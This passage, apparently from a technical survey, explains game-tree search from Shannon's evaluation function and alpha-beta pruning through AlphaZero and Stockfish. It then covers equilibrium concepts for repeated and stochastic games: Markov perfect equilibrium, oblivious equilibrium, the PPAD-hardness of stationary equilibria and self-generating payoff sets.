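Shannon proposed this method for chess in 1950, after showing that a full search was impractical. It relies on an *evaluation function*, a formula that turns a position into a number f. His example adds up points for each side and subtracts Black's total from White's. A king is worth 200 points, a queen 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. Each legal move adds a tenth of a point, and each weak pawn (one that is doubled, backward or isolated) subtracts half a point.

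Suppose White has a rook where Black has a knight, and has one more isolated pawn and ten more legal moves than Black. Then f = 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the formula puts White two and a half pawns ahead. A king is worth 200, so checkmate outweighs everything else.

To look further ahead, the program applies f only to the last positions it reaches. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest values of f that Black can reach after these moves are +1, −7 and −6 respectively, so White picks the first move.

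The formula is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, f puts White nine points ahead, but the lead lasts only one move. Shannon therefore wanted programs to continue such lines until the position was quiet before applying the formula.

### Alpha-beta pruning

A search of limited depth still grows exponentially, but it can skip many lines without changing its result. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, uses a tree with two moves for the first player, A and B, and two replies to each. The program goes through it from left to right:

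1. The replies to A lead to estimates of 3 and 6. The opponent would choose 3, so A is worth 3.
2. The first reply to B leads to an estimate of 2. The opponent can hold the first player to 2 or less after B, so B is worse than A.
3. The program skips the other reply to B. Whether its estimate is −100 or +100, the first player chooses A and the tree is worth 3.

Computer scientists call this *alpha-beta pruning*. Alpha is the result the first player can already secure elsewhere in the tree, and beta is the result to which the opponent can already limit the first player. Once alpha is at least as high as beta, the program stops examining the current position.

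Suppose there are b moves per turn and the search looks d turns ahead. Proving that the first player can get at least v requires checking one move at each of the first player's turns but every reply by the opponent, which makes b^(d/2) end points if d is even. Proving that the opponent can hold the first player to v requires another b^(d/2). The two sets share only the end point that best play leads to, so the search must examine at least 2b^(d/2) − 1 end points. If d is odd, the two proofs have b^((d+1)/2) and b^((d−1)/2) end points. The tree above has b = d = 2, and the program examined the minimum of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 of its four end points.

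In a search ten turns deep with 30 possible moves per turn, alpha-beta pruning examines at least 48.6 million end points, compared with 5.9 × 10^14 for a plain search. With the same effort, it can search almost twice as deep. But an 80-turn game would still require examining at least 2.4 × 10^59 end points, so pruning does not remove the need for estimates.

Pruning skips histories that cannot affect the choice at the root, while a transposition table merges histories that reach the same position. Programs use both methods together, and neither changes the value that the search would otherwise compute, provided that stored results don't depend on the moves that led to the position. Programs also use *forward pruning*, which drops moves that merely look bad and can therefore miss the best one.

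The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it examined B before A, it would need all four estimates, and in the worst case alpha-beta examines all b^d end points. Programs therefore search to depth one, then two, then three, starting each search with the best move from the previous one. The shallow searches take little time compared with the last one. Strong programs examine the best move first at more than 90% of positions, according to Plaat.

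### What errors in the estimates do

Suppose each estimate at the edge is within e of the true value. One step back, the program takes the highest or lowest of several estimates, or their average if the move is decided by chance. Changing each number by at most e changes the highest, the lowest and the average by at most e, so the result is also within e of the true value. Repeating this argument back to the root shows that the value there is off by at most e, whatever the depth.

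If the estimated value of each move is off by at most e, choosing the move with the highest estimate can lose up to 2e. For example, if the best move is worth 10 and another is worth 8, an error of 1 in each estimate could make both look worth 9, and the program might choose the worse one and lose 2. The loss cannot exceed 2e because the best move's estimate is at most e too low, the chosen move's estimate is at least as high, and the chosen move is worth at least its estimate minus e. This limit applies to a single decision, and a player can make such a mistake at every turn.

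Discounting shrinks the error as values are carried back to the root. If a payoff one turn later counts for only g times as much, with g below 1, each step back multiplies the bound on the error by g. After d steps, the root value is off by at most g^d × e, and the chosen move is worth at most 2g^d × e less than the best move. With g = 0.9 and e = 10, the root value is off by at most about 1.2 at depth 20 and by less than 0.1 at depth 44.

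In chess, a win in 60 moves counts as much as a win in ten, so there is no discounting. A deeper search therefore has no better worst-case guarantee until it reaches the end of the game. If all the estimates after the best move are e too low and all those after a worse move are e too high, every search that stops before the end makes the same error in comparing the two moves.

The guarantee is of no use for chess, where the true value of a position is 1, 0 or −1. If an evaluation function were always off by less than one half, rounding its estimates would give the exact result of every position, and chess would be strongly solved without any search. Without such a function, e is at least one half, so the guarantee allows a loss of 2e, which is at least 1 and can turn a win into a draw.

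These limits also apply only to games that are zero-sum or have a single player. Suppose player 2 chooses between payoffs of (100, 5) and (0, 5.1), with player 1's payoff first. Errors of 0.1 in the estimates of player 2's payoffs can make the first option look better for player 2. The search then predicts 100 for player 1, who will get 0.

### When deeper search makes worse choices

Errors in practice are unlikely to combine in this way, and chess programs do play better when they search deeper. But Nau (1980), in *Pathology on Game Trees*, proved that random errors can also make depth harmful. In his trees, every position where the choice matters has m good moves and n bad ones, and the errors at the edge are independent of each other. For almost all error distributions and all but finitely many values of m and n, the chance of choosing a good move approaches m/(m + n) as the search gets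 deeper, the same as picking at random, because the moves increasingly receive the same value.

Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the same effect in a game devised by Judea Pearl. Each square of a board contains a 1 with probability 0.382 and a 0 otherwise. One player cuts the board in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square remains. The player who moved last wins if that square contains a 1. The evaluation function counts the 1s still on the board and becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game.

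Nau compared this with a game on the same board in which neighbouring positions are similar. Each move in the tree gets a score of +1 or −1 at random, and a final square contains a 1 if the scores along the path to it add up to more than zero. The table shows how often the program chooses correctly with 14 moves left, in positions where one half of the board wins and the other loses. Choosing at random would be right half the time.

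| Moves searched ahead | Pearl's game | Game with similar neighbouring positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 10 | 54.2% | 97.3% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

The figures for Pearl's game are exact calculations, and the others come from simulations of 3,200 games. When the search looks 13 or more moves ahead, it reaches the end of the game and always chooses correctly. Nau suggested that chess is more like the second game, because a strong position usually leads to other strong positions. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) reports that using real-valued positions and modeling the errors more realistically is enough to remove the effect.

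### Sampling the continuations

Chance moves can make even a shallow search too large. If each action can lead to a million different states, a full search two actions deep has at least 10^12 end points. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a program can sample these outcomes instead. A *Markov decision process* has one player who chooses actions and collects rewards, while chance picks the next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The program needs only a simulator that draws such states at random. To estimate the value of a state with h steps still to search, it proceeds as follows:

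1. For each of the k available actions, draw C next states from the simulator.
2. Estimate the value of each of these states in the same way, with h − 1 steps left. When no steps are left, use zero.
3. Average the C estimates, multiply by the discount factor g and add the immediate reward.
4. Take the highest result among the actions.

For a search H steps deep, the work grows as (kC)^H. It doesn't depend on the number of states, because the samples are only used to estimate an average, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on the sample size, as in an opinion poll. If sampling adds an error of at most s at each step, the error with h steps left is at most g times the sum of s and the error with h − 1 steps left. The error with H steps left is therefore at most s/(1 − g) plus g^H times the error with no steps left. This bound holds with high probability, because a sample can be unrepresentative.

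The work still grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, g = 0.9 and a permitted loss of 1 out of a possible total of 10, the formulas of Kearns and colleagues give 79 steps and about 55 billion samples per action. The resulting tree has some 10^872 end points. Drawing fewer samples further from the root reduces the work to about its square root, which doesn't help much here. Replacing the zeros at the edge with an evaluation function also helps, because a shorter search is then enough.

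They also proved that no method that relies only on a simulator can avoid exponential growth in general. For example, suppose a tree of depth H has two branches at each point and a reward at just one of its 2^H end points. With no information about where the reward is, a program needs a number of simulator calls that grows in proportion to 2^H. If every action has just one possible outcome, there is nothing to sample, and their method becomes an ordinary search.

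### Learned values and AlphaZero

*Monte Carlo tree search*, which dates from 2006, also samples continuations, but it spends most of its effort on promising moves. Each pass has three stages:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves with the highest average result so far, plus a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried.
2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree and estimate its value. Early programs did this by playing random moves to the end of the game.
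3. Include the result in the averages of all the moves on the path.

After many passes, the program plays the move it has tried most often. The method worked much better than minimax in Go, which has no simple equivalent of counting pieces. But with a limited number of passes, the program can miss a single strong reply that alpha-beta would have found at the same depth.

DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to this search and beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, 4–1 in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its network takes a position, estimates the result and gives each move a probability. The estimate replaces the random game in stage 2, and the probabilities increase the bonus for promising moves in stage 1. After each batch of games, training brings the network's probabilities closer to the moves the search tried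 most often, and its estimates closer to the actual results. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) recounts that in late 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then the leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72.

Stockfish then adopted learned estimates while keeping alpha-beta search. According to *PAWN* (2026), its type of network came from computer shogi in 2018. Evaluation is fast because the program can update the network's calculation after each move instead of recomputing everything. The first version with such a network, in 2020, gained about 130 Elo points. On the Elo scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%.

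Both designs are still in use. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish also won that season's Top Chess Engine Championship, beating the newcomer Reckless 59–41 in the final, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new network raised Leela's rating by over 100 points and that Leela has beaten Stockfish in some side events.

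The two lines of work also draw on each other. The Stockfish developers trained the network in version 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had evaluated. With a good enough estimate, a program needs hardly any search. A DeepMind network with 270 million parameters reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess just by evaluating the available moves.

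### Strong play without a proof

Stockfish 18 examines over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware, and it is stronger than any human even on old computers. But it doesn't solve chess, because a solution requires a proof that the result holds against every reply, and Stockfish's record covers only the games it has played.

Tests by the program's developers show that it is imperfect. The developers play games in pairs, with the same opening and the colours reversed. A perfect player could never lose a pair on total score, because any disadvantage the opening gives it in one game becomes its advantage in the other. Version 19 won more than three times as many pairs against version 18 as it lost, but it did lose some, so neither version is perfect.

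Even when every estimate is right, the proof can be most of the work, as it was in Takizawa's solution of Othello.

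## Equilibria in which players respond to the past

A search that estimates part of the game works best when the game is zero-sum, because each position then has a single value under best play. If the players' interests partly coincide, the same position can have several equilibria with different payoffs. The players can then choose among these equilibria based on earlier moves, even if those moves no longer matter under the rules. This lets them reward or punish each other for past play, and a solver that merges histories misses the equilibria in which they do so.

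### Rewards and threats over two rounds

Two players simultaneously choose C (cooperate), D (defect) or P (punish). They see the result, play one more round, and add up their payoffs. The table shows the payoffs for one round, with player 1's first.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D | Player 2: P |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: C** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: D** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: P** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

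If the game lasted only one round, D against D would be a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switched would get 0 instead of 3. P against P would also be an equilibrium, because switching would lower a player's payoff from 1 to 0. C against C would not, because either player could get 5 by switching to D. There would also be a randomised equilibrium, in which each player plays D with probability 1/4 and P with probability 3/4.

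With two rounds, the players can do better by making their second move depend on the first round. Both start with C. In the second round they play D if both played C, and P after anything else. Each player earns 4 + 3 = 7. A player who switches to D in the first round gets 5 and then 1, a total of 6. The threat to play P is credible because P against P is an equilibrium, so neither player can gain by refusing to carry it out. In Bonanno's example, the monopolist could gain by not carrying out its threat of a price war.

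If the players ignore the past, they play the second round the same way whatever happens in the first. The first round must then also be a one-round equilibrium, so each player gets at most 3 + 3 = 6 in pure strategies.

In the cooperative equilibrium, each player would earn 2 more after a defection if both played D instead of P. If they expect to agree on D, the threat of P no longer deters defection.

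Either of two pure equilibria can follow each of the nine possible outcomes of the first round, so a solver has to consider 2^9 = 512 ways to continue. Each of them turns the first round into a different game, because it adds 3 or 1 to each payoff in the table. Solving all 512 games gives 848 subgame-perfect equilibria in pure strategies. A game of three rounds has 81 histories before the last round, and so 2^81 ≈ 2.4 × 10^24 ways to choose the equilibria of that round.

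The nine histories meet the conditions for merging, because the remaining round is the same after each and past payoffs only add a constant. Merging them leaves four pure equilibria, with payoffs to each player of 6, 4, 4 and 2. In the earlier coupon example, merging removed an equilibrium because one player was indifferent. Here nobody is indifferent, and merging removes equilibria because the final round has more than one.

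### Repetition with and without an end

Without P, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. D gives a higher payoff than C whatever the opponent does, so D against D is the only equilibrium of one round. If the players know how many rounds there are, both play D in the last one after every history. Nothing they do in the round before can change this, so they play D there too, and so on back to the start. A 20-round game has about 2.7 × 10^11 histories before the last round, but the solver only has to solve the one-round game once.

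The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* applies the same reasoning to a chain store that faces a possible entrant in each of 20 markets, one after another. The store will not fight the last entrant, so it gains nothing in the 19th market from building a reputation for fighting. The same argument applies to each earlier market, so the store never fights. Selten called this a paradox in 1978 because a real store might well fight the first few entrants.

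Equilibrium play in these games doesn't depend on the past because the last round has only one equilibrium. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, repeating a game enough times makes it possible to approximate every feasible average payoff that gives each player at least what they can guarantee themselves. One condition is that players have something to lose in the final rounds. In the game with C, D and P, both players can, in equilibrium, play C until the last round and then D, switching to P for the rest of the game if anyone deviates. Over 100 rounds each earns 399, compared with 300 if both always play D.

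An endless game has no last round from which to work backward. Suppose payoffs are discounted by a factor of g per round, as in the previous section. In the endless prisoner's dilemma, each player can play C as long as both have always done so, and D forever after any deviation. Cooperating forever is worth 4 + 4g + 4g² + … = 4/(1 − g). Defecting is worth 5 now and 3 in every later round, or 5 + 3g/(1 − g). Cooperating is at least as good if 4 ≥ 5(1 − g) + 3g, so these strategies form an equilibrium when g ≥ 1/2. Both players playing D forever is also an equilibrium, for every g.

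The *folk theorem* describes how many other equilibria there are. It got its name because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published it. A player's *minmax* payoff is the lowest payoff that the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 3, since the opponent can always play D. By the theorem, if g is close enough to 1, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than their minmax payoff can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved this in 1986. For three or more players, they added a condition that lets the others punish one player without punishing themselves equally.

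For example, player 1 could defect in every fifth round while player 2 always cooperates. Their average payoffs would be about 4.2 and 3.2, so player 2 would still do better than 3, the payoff after a breakdown. Infinitely many such divisions are possible, so there is no single answer for the solver to find.

Cutting the game off after many rounds doesn't solve the problem. In a zero-sum game, discounting makes the error from the cut shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. But in the prisoner's dilemma with 100 rounds, or a billion, the only equilibrium is for both players to always defect. The limit of these equilibria therefore misses all the cooperative equilibria of the endless game. The truncated game does have cooperative approximate equilibria. With g = 0.9 and 100 rounds, a player who deviates from the strategy above can gain only by defecting at the very end, which adds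 at most 0.9^99 ≈ 0.00003 to the payoff as valued at the start. Backward induction eliminates cooperation because of this tiny gain.

### The payoff-relevant state

Economists often exclude equilibria of this kind by requiring strategies to depend only on the *payoff-relevant state*, the part of the past that still affects available moves or future payoffs. In many models the state is obvious, for example, the number of machines each firm owns. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) showed how to derive it from the rules of any game in a large class.

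Their method sorts the histories at each date into groups. A grouping is consistent if two conditions hold:

1. All histories in a group leave the same moves available, now and later.
2. If the other players treat all histories in a group alike, each player ranks their own ways of continuing in the same order after every history in the group.

Putting every history in its own group is always consistent, but it saves no computation. Maskin and Tirole proved that there is exactly one coarsest consistent grouping if players who move at the same time can affect each other's decisions. This is because a player never needs to distinguish more histories when the others distinguish fewer. The groups in this coarsest grouping are the payoff-relevant states. A *Markov strategy* treats all histories in a group alike, and a *Markov perfect equilibrium* is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies.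 The name refers to Markov processes, which are random processes whose future depends only on their current state.

A simpler test is to compare payoffs. Let u(h, f) be a player's payoff when f, the list of all current and later moves, completes history h. Two histories h and h′ with the same available moves belong to the same state if, for each player,

u(h′, f) = a × u(h, f) + b,

where a is positive and b may depend on the other players' current moves. This is more generous than the condition for merging positions, which required b to be a constant. Suppose player 1 gets a bonus of 10 after h′ whenever player 2 now plays "left", and no such bonus after h. Player 1 moves at the same time and cannot influence the bonus, so the best reply is the same in both cases. But b may not depend on the others' later moves, because they might respond to what player 1 does now.

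A finite game with finitely many moves always has a Markov perfect equilibrium. To find one, a solver works backward and picks the same Nash equilibrium for all histories in a group, so it solves one small game per state at each date. If the other players ignore payoff-irrelevant events, a player gains nothing by responding to them, so no player can profit by deviating from a Markov perfect equilibrium, even to a strategy that uses the full history.

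In a repeated game, past moves affect later payoffs only by adding a constant. If strategies cannot depend on the date, every Markov perfect equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game repeats the same single-round equilibrium forever. The infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma therefore has one such equilibrium, in which both players always defect.

### Arguments for and against the restriction

Maskin and Tirole argue that restricting players to Markov strategies leaves fewer equilibria, which sharpens predictions, and makes models easier for economists to estimate and simulate. They also argue from principle. Markov strategies are the simplest ones consistent with rational play, because no player conditions on an event merely because others do. Players behave the same way whenever they face the same strategic situation, however they reached it. And events that barely affect payoffs should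 barely affect behaviour.

The appeal to minor causes raises a technical difficulty because a tiny change in payoffs can make every event slightly payoff-relevant. Every strategy then counts as Markov, and the restriction excludes nothing. Maskin and Tirole propose selecting equilibria of the altered game that are close to Markov perfect equilibria of the original, and they prove that such equilibria exist for almost all games.

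Another argument is that some equilibria that rely on irrelevant events are fragile. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris call an equilibrium *purifiable* if nearby behaviour is still an equilibrium when every player has small, private and random extra reasons to prefer one move to another. They show that in games where players move in turn and at most one is long-lived, all purifiable equilibria are Markov. In the coupon example, player 2 was indifferent between keeping the coupon and giving it away, so a slight private preference would determine player 2's choice, whether or not player 1 had paid.

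This argument doesn't apply to the two-round game above, where both players move at once and strictly prefer their equilibrium moves, so a small disturbance doesn't change their threats. It also doesn't apply to two long-lived players in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The main objection to restricting players to Markov strategies is that it removes cooperation by assumption. An economist who wants to know whether two firms can keep prices high by threatening a price war cannot find out from a model in which firms can't react to past prices. The folk theorem shows that patient players in a repeated game can cooperate in many ways, but they never cooperate in a Markov model of the same game.

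Whether cooperation survives can depend on the timing of moves. Suppose the players of the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma move in alternate rounds, and each move stays in force until that player's next turn. The opponent's current move then affects payoffs, so it is part of the state, and "copy the opponent" is a Markov strategy.

- A player who faces C can copy it and get 4 per round, or play D and get 5 once and 3 from then on. Copying is at least as good if g ≥ 1/2.
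- A player who faces D can copy it and get 3 per round, or play C and get 0 once and 4 from then on. Copying is at least as good if g ≤ 3/4.

If g is between 1/2 and 3/4, cooperation is therefore a Markov perfect equilibrium, although the payoffs are the same as in the simultaneous game. Maskin and Tirole used alternating moves in their 1988 work on competition between two firms.

Ariel Rubinstein made a different objection, which Maskin and Tirole quote. In his example, two players bargain over a surplus, and player 1's strategy is always to demand 50%. Even if player 1 has demanded 60% for 17 rounds in a row, the Markov restriction makes player 2 keep expecting 50%. This rules out the learning that sequential games are supposed to model. Maskin and Tirole answer that player 2 would then be uncertain about player 1's preferences. Such a game needs a version of Markov perfect equilibrium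 in which beliefs are part of the state and change with experience.

### Industries with many firms

The Markov restriction replaces histories with states, but there can still be too many states. Economists ran into this problem with the model that Richard Ericson and Ariel Pakes published in 1995. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) explains that the model covers most empirical work on how industries evolve.

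Each firm has a level that describes, for instance, the quality of its product. In every period, the firms earn profits that depend on all their levels, and each decides how much to invest. Investment raises the chance of reaching a higher level. Firms can also enter or leave the market. If x is the list of all levels, firm i's value satisfies

V_i(x) = the maximum over investments a of [profit_i(a, x) + g × the average of V_i over the next list of levels].

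The average depends on the strategies of the other firms. If these are fixed, firm i faces a Markov decision process, the one-player problem from the previous section. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, stresses that this equivalence fails when all players adjust their strategies at the same time. A solver that repeatedly improves each firm's strategy in turn may therefore never converge. Ulrich Doraszelski and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 2010 that when firms can decide to enter or leave, an equilibrium in which no firm randomises may not exist.

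With ten firms and ten quality levels, there are 10^10 possible lists of the firms' levels. If the firms are interchangeable, only the number of firms at each level matters, which leaves 92,378 possibilities. A firm's strategy must still distinguish its own level from those of its nine rivals, so it has 10 × 48,620 = 486,200 entries. This reduction is exact for equilibria in which all firms use the same strategy, but it excludes those in which identical firms behave differently. Computing each entry also takes work, because if every firm's level can rise, fall or stay the same, a single state can lead to 3^10 = 59,049 combinations of changes.

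Treating firms as interchangeable reduces the number of states, but twenty firms can still be distributed across 40 levels in about 2.8 × 10^15 ways. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2008), in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms*, calculate that storing a strategy for this industry would take over 20 million gigabytes. Economists can estimate firms' costs from their observed decisions without solving the model, but they have to solve it to predict the effect of a new policy.

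Weintraub and colleagues therefore proposed *oblivious equilibrium*, in which each firm considers only its own level and the long-run average distribution of levels in the industry, not its rivals' current levels. With 40 levels, a strategy has about 40 entries, however many firms there are. A solver looks for a strategy that is best for a single firm, given the average distribution that results when every firm uses that strategy.

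Luck averages out across many firms. If each firm independently has an even chance of a good year, the share of firms that have one typically varies by about 16 percentage points with ten firms, but by only 1.6 points with 1,000. The theorem in the 2008 paper shows that oblivious equilibria come close to Markov perfect ones as the market grows, provided that the random shocks hit each firm separately and the distribution of firm sizes has a "light tail", so that no firm stays dominant. A software company that ignored a firm like Microsoft would be making a serious mistake, however many small competitors there were.

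The number of firms needed for a good approximation depends on the industry. In the working version of the paper, Weintraub and colleagues found useful approximations with hundreds of firms and sometimes with tens. In their later tests, the approximation worked well in one example even though the four largest firms held almost the whole market, while another example required over a thousand firms. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (2010) shows that the conditions under which the method works also make an industry fragmented as the number of firms grows.

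In 2017, Bar Ifrach and Gabriel Weintraub proposed a compromise that tracks the few dominant firms and summarises the others by a few statistics, such as their average level. *The Use of Symmetry for Models with Variable-size Variables* (2023) notes that J − 1 statistics are enough to describe a firm's J − 1 interchangeable rivals exactly, and predicts that in many cases each further statistic will add less. Weintraub and colleagues had considered strategies based on summary statistics for their 2008 paper, but could not prove that the resulting equilibria would be close to Markov perfect ones.

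### Working backward, and strategies that never change

A *stochastic game*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, has a list of states. In each state, the players' moves determine their immediate payoffs and the probabilities of the next state. Shapley showed that in a two-player zero-sum game with discounting, each player has an optimal *stationary* strategy, which uses the same move probabilities every time a state recurs. If the number of states is manageable, a solver can approximate the values of the states by starting from any guess and working backward one step at a time. Each step multiplies the error by at most the discount factor g.

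With other payoffs, the moves that backward induction picks may never settle. Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman found small examples, which Hansen and Nie (2025) cite in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*. The following game is of this type, with g = 3/4.

| State | Who moves | Move | Payoffs (player 1, player 2) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 1 | keep | 1, 0 | 1 |
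| 1 | player 1 | send | 0, 3 | 2 |
| 2 | player 2 | keep | 3, 1 | 2 |
| 2 | player 2 | send | 0, 0 | 1 |

The game has no stationary equilibrium without randomising. If player 2 always keeps, player 1 should send. If player 1 always sends, player 2 should send too. If player 2 always sends, player 1 should keep, and then player 2 should keep, which leads back to the start. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12.

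Backward induction instead finds moves that change with time. With one step left, both players keep. With two steps left, the move is send in state 1 and keep in state 2. With three left, it is send in both states, and with four left, it is keep in state 1 and send in state 2. With five or six left, it is keep in both. The moves for two to six remaining steps then repeat in the same order, however long the game is. In the endless game, the players can follow the same cycle if they share a clock, and their strategies need an entry for each combination of state and point in the five-step cycle.

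Allowing strategies to vary with time generally makes games easier to solve. Sandholm and Singh, in *Lossy Stochastic Game Abstraction with Bounds*, attach the time to each state, so the number of states grows only in proportion to the length of the game. If a single player moves in each state, backward induction picks that player's best move at every state and time.

When players move simultaneously, the solver would have to find a Nash equilibrium at every state and time, and no fast method for this is known. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, explain that a weaker concept, *coarse correlated equilibrium*, avoids this difficulty. In such an equilibrium, a shared random signal assigns each player an action, and no player can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. Linear programming finds such a signal quickly for one round,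 so a solver can cut off the game after enough steps and solve one linear programme per state and step. With g = 0.9 and an error of 1% of the largest possible total payoff, 47 steps are enough, so a game with 1,000 states takes 47,000 small linear programmes.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that coarse correlated equilibria become hard to compute if they must be stationary. Their result uses *PPAD*, a class of search problems that always have a solution. In the standard example, a short program computes, for each of 2^n points, which point comes before it and which comes after it, if any. The points therefore form separate lines and loops. Given the starting point of one line, the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends. Following the line always leads to such a point, but the line may have exponentially many points.

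A problem is *PPAD-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in the class PPAD. Most theorists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has ruled one out, and one would exist if P = NP. PPAD-hardness is therefore weaker evidence of intractability than the EXPTIME-hardness of chess on large boards. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for one-round games with two players.

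Daskalakis and colleagues proved that stationary equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute, even approximately, for two players who take turns and g = 1/2. In their construction, each state belongs to one player, who has two moves, and the probability of one move represents a number between 0 and 1. The payoffs and transitions force the number at each state to be a function of the numbers at other states, so the states act like gates in a circuit. The circuit can contain loops, so a stationary equilibrium has to satisfy all the gates at once. If strategies may vary with time, the numbers at each step depend only on the numbers one step later, and a solver can compute them one step at a time.

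Hansen and Nie proved that for two players who take turns, the problem is also in PPAD, and hence PPAD-complete. They also simplified the hardness proof and showed that, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the problem is hard for every permitted error below about 0.0006. With three players, a game's stationary equilibria can all involve irrational numbers, even if its rules contain only whole numbers and fractions.

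In these constructions, control over the next state passes back and forth between the players. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium remains PPAD-complete even when one player alone controls the transitions and both affect the payoffs. If the players may draw one random signal at the start and use it throughout, simple learning methods find an equilibrium efficiently in these single-controller games. The signal can link the players' behaviour across different states and visits, which a stationary rule cannot do.

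Both papers also considered a weaker requirement, under which players must not be able to gain by deviating on average over the possible starting states, rather than from every state. For a fixed error, their hardness proofs relied on the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture, which holds that it is PPAD-hard to satisfy even all but a small fraction of a circuit's gates. Panageas, Shein and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* that OpenAI announced a proof of a stronger form of this conjecture in 2026. That proof would make these results unconditional.

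Accepting larger errors helps only to a point. According to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), the best polynomial-time method for one-round games with two players finds strategies from which neither can gain more than about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the number of players grows, the known guarantees weaken toward 1, which guarantees nothing. Deng and colleagues showed that if solving the line problem takes nearly exponential time, no fixed error below 1 is achievable in polynomial time for every fixed number of players. The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic reported against the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 2026 don't directly contradict this assumption, because its original formulation allows for savings of that size.

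Stationary equilibria can also give players lower payoffs than equilibria that use the past. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025), a paper on finding the best correlated equilibria of stochastic games, notes that stationary strategies are not guaranteed to achieve the best result when payoffs are not zero-sum. Finding the best stationary correlated equilibrium is NP-hard, and the problem is still NP-hard if players have a fixed amount of memory.

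## Summarising the past by a promised payoff or a finite machine

Markov strategies keep a game small by leaving out most of the past, so they rule out equilibria that depend on rewards and punishments for past play. Players can keep those equilibria without storing histories if the state records the payoff each player will earn from then on. They can also use strategies with a fixed number of internal states, which respond to past play without necessarily recording its details.

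### The promised payoff as a state

In an infinitely repeated game, the game that remains after any history is identical to the game at the start. A history can only change which equilibrium the players follow next, and only the payoffs of that equilibrium matter to them when they choose a move. *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti, 1990) therefore studies the set of equilibrium payoffs instead of the strategies behind them. The paper covers games in which players observe each other's moves imperfectly, but the version below assumes they observe every move.

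It is convenient to multiply all discounted totals by 1 − g, so that earning 2 in every round is worth 2. Let W be a set of payoff pairs that the players might promise each other for the rest of the game, and let p_i be the lowest payoff to player i in W. If the players choose the moves a now and the promise w from W applies afterwards, player i gets

v_i = (1 − g) × u_i(a) + g × w_i,

where u_i(a) is the payoff in this round. Let d_i(a) be the most that player i could earn in this round by changing only their own move. Player i has no reason to deviate if

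(1 − g) × u_i(a) + g × w_i ≥ (1 − g) × d_i(a) + g × p_i.

The right-hand side uses the harshest punishment in W, because if that does not deter the player, no other promise in W will. The operator B maps W to B(W), the set of payoff pairs v produced by some moves a and some promise w in W that satisfy this condition for both players.

Pearce and colleagues call a set *self-generating* if B(W) contains all of W. The players can keep every promise in such a set. They make the moves that support the current promise, then go on to the next one, which is also in W and can be kept the same way. If someone deviates, they switch to the promise that is worst for that player. No player gains from a single deviation, so the strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The set of all equilibrium payoffs is also self-generating, because every equilibrium consists of current moves followed by an equilibrium.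 It is therefore the largest self-generating set.

Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays 2 each if both players cooperate (C), 0 each if both defect (D), and 3 to a lone defector and −1 to the other player. Let W contain only the pairs (2, 2) and (0, 0), and let g = 1/2. Whatever the opponent does, a player gains 1 in the current round by playing D instead of C. By the condition, a player who is supposed to play C therefore needs a promise at least (1 − g)/g = 1 above the worst one, which is 0.

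| Moves now | Promise the players need | Promises in W that qualify | Resulting payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | at least 1 for both | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| D, C | at least 1 for player 2 | (2, 2) | (2.5, 0.5) |
| C, D | at least 1 for player 1 | (2, 2) | (0.5, 2.5) |
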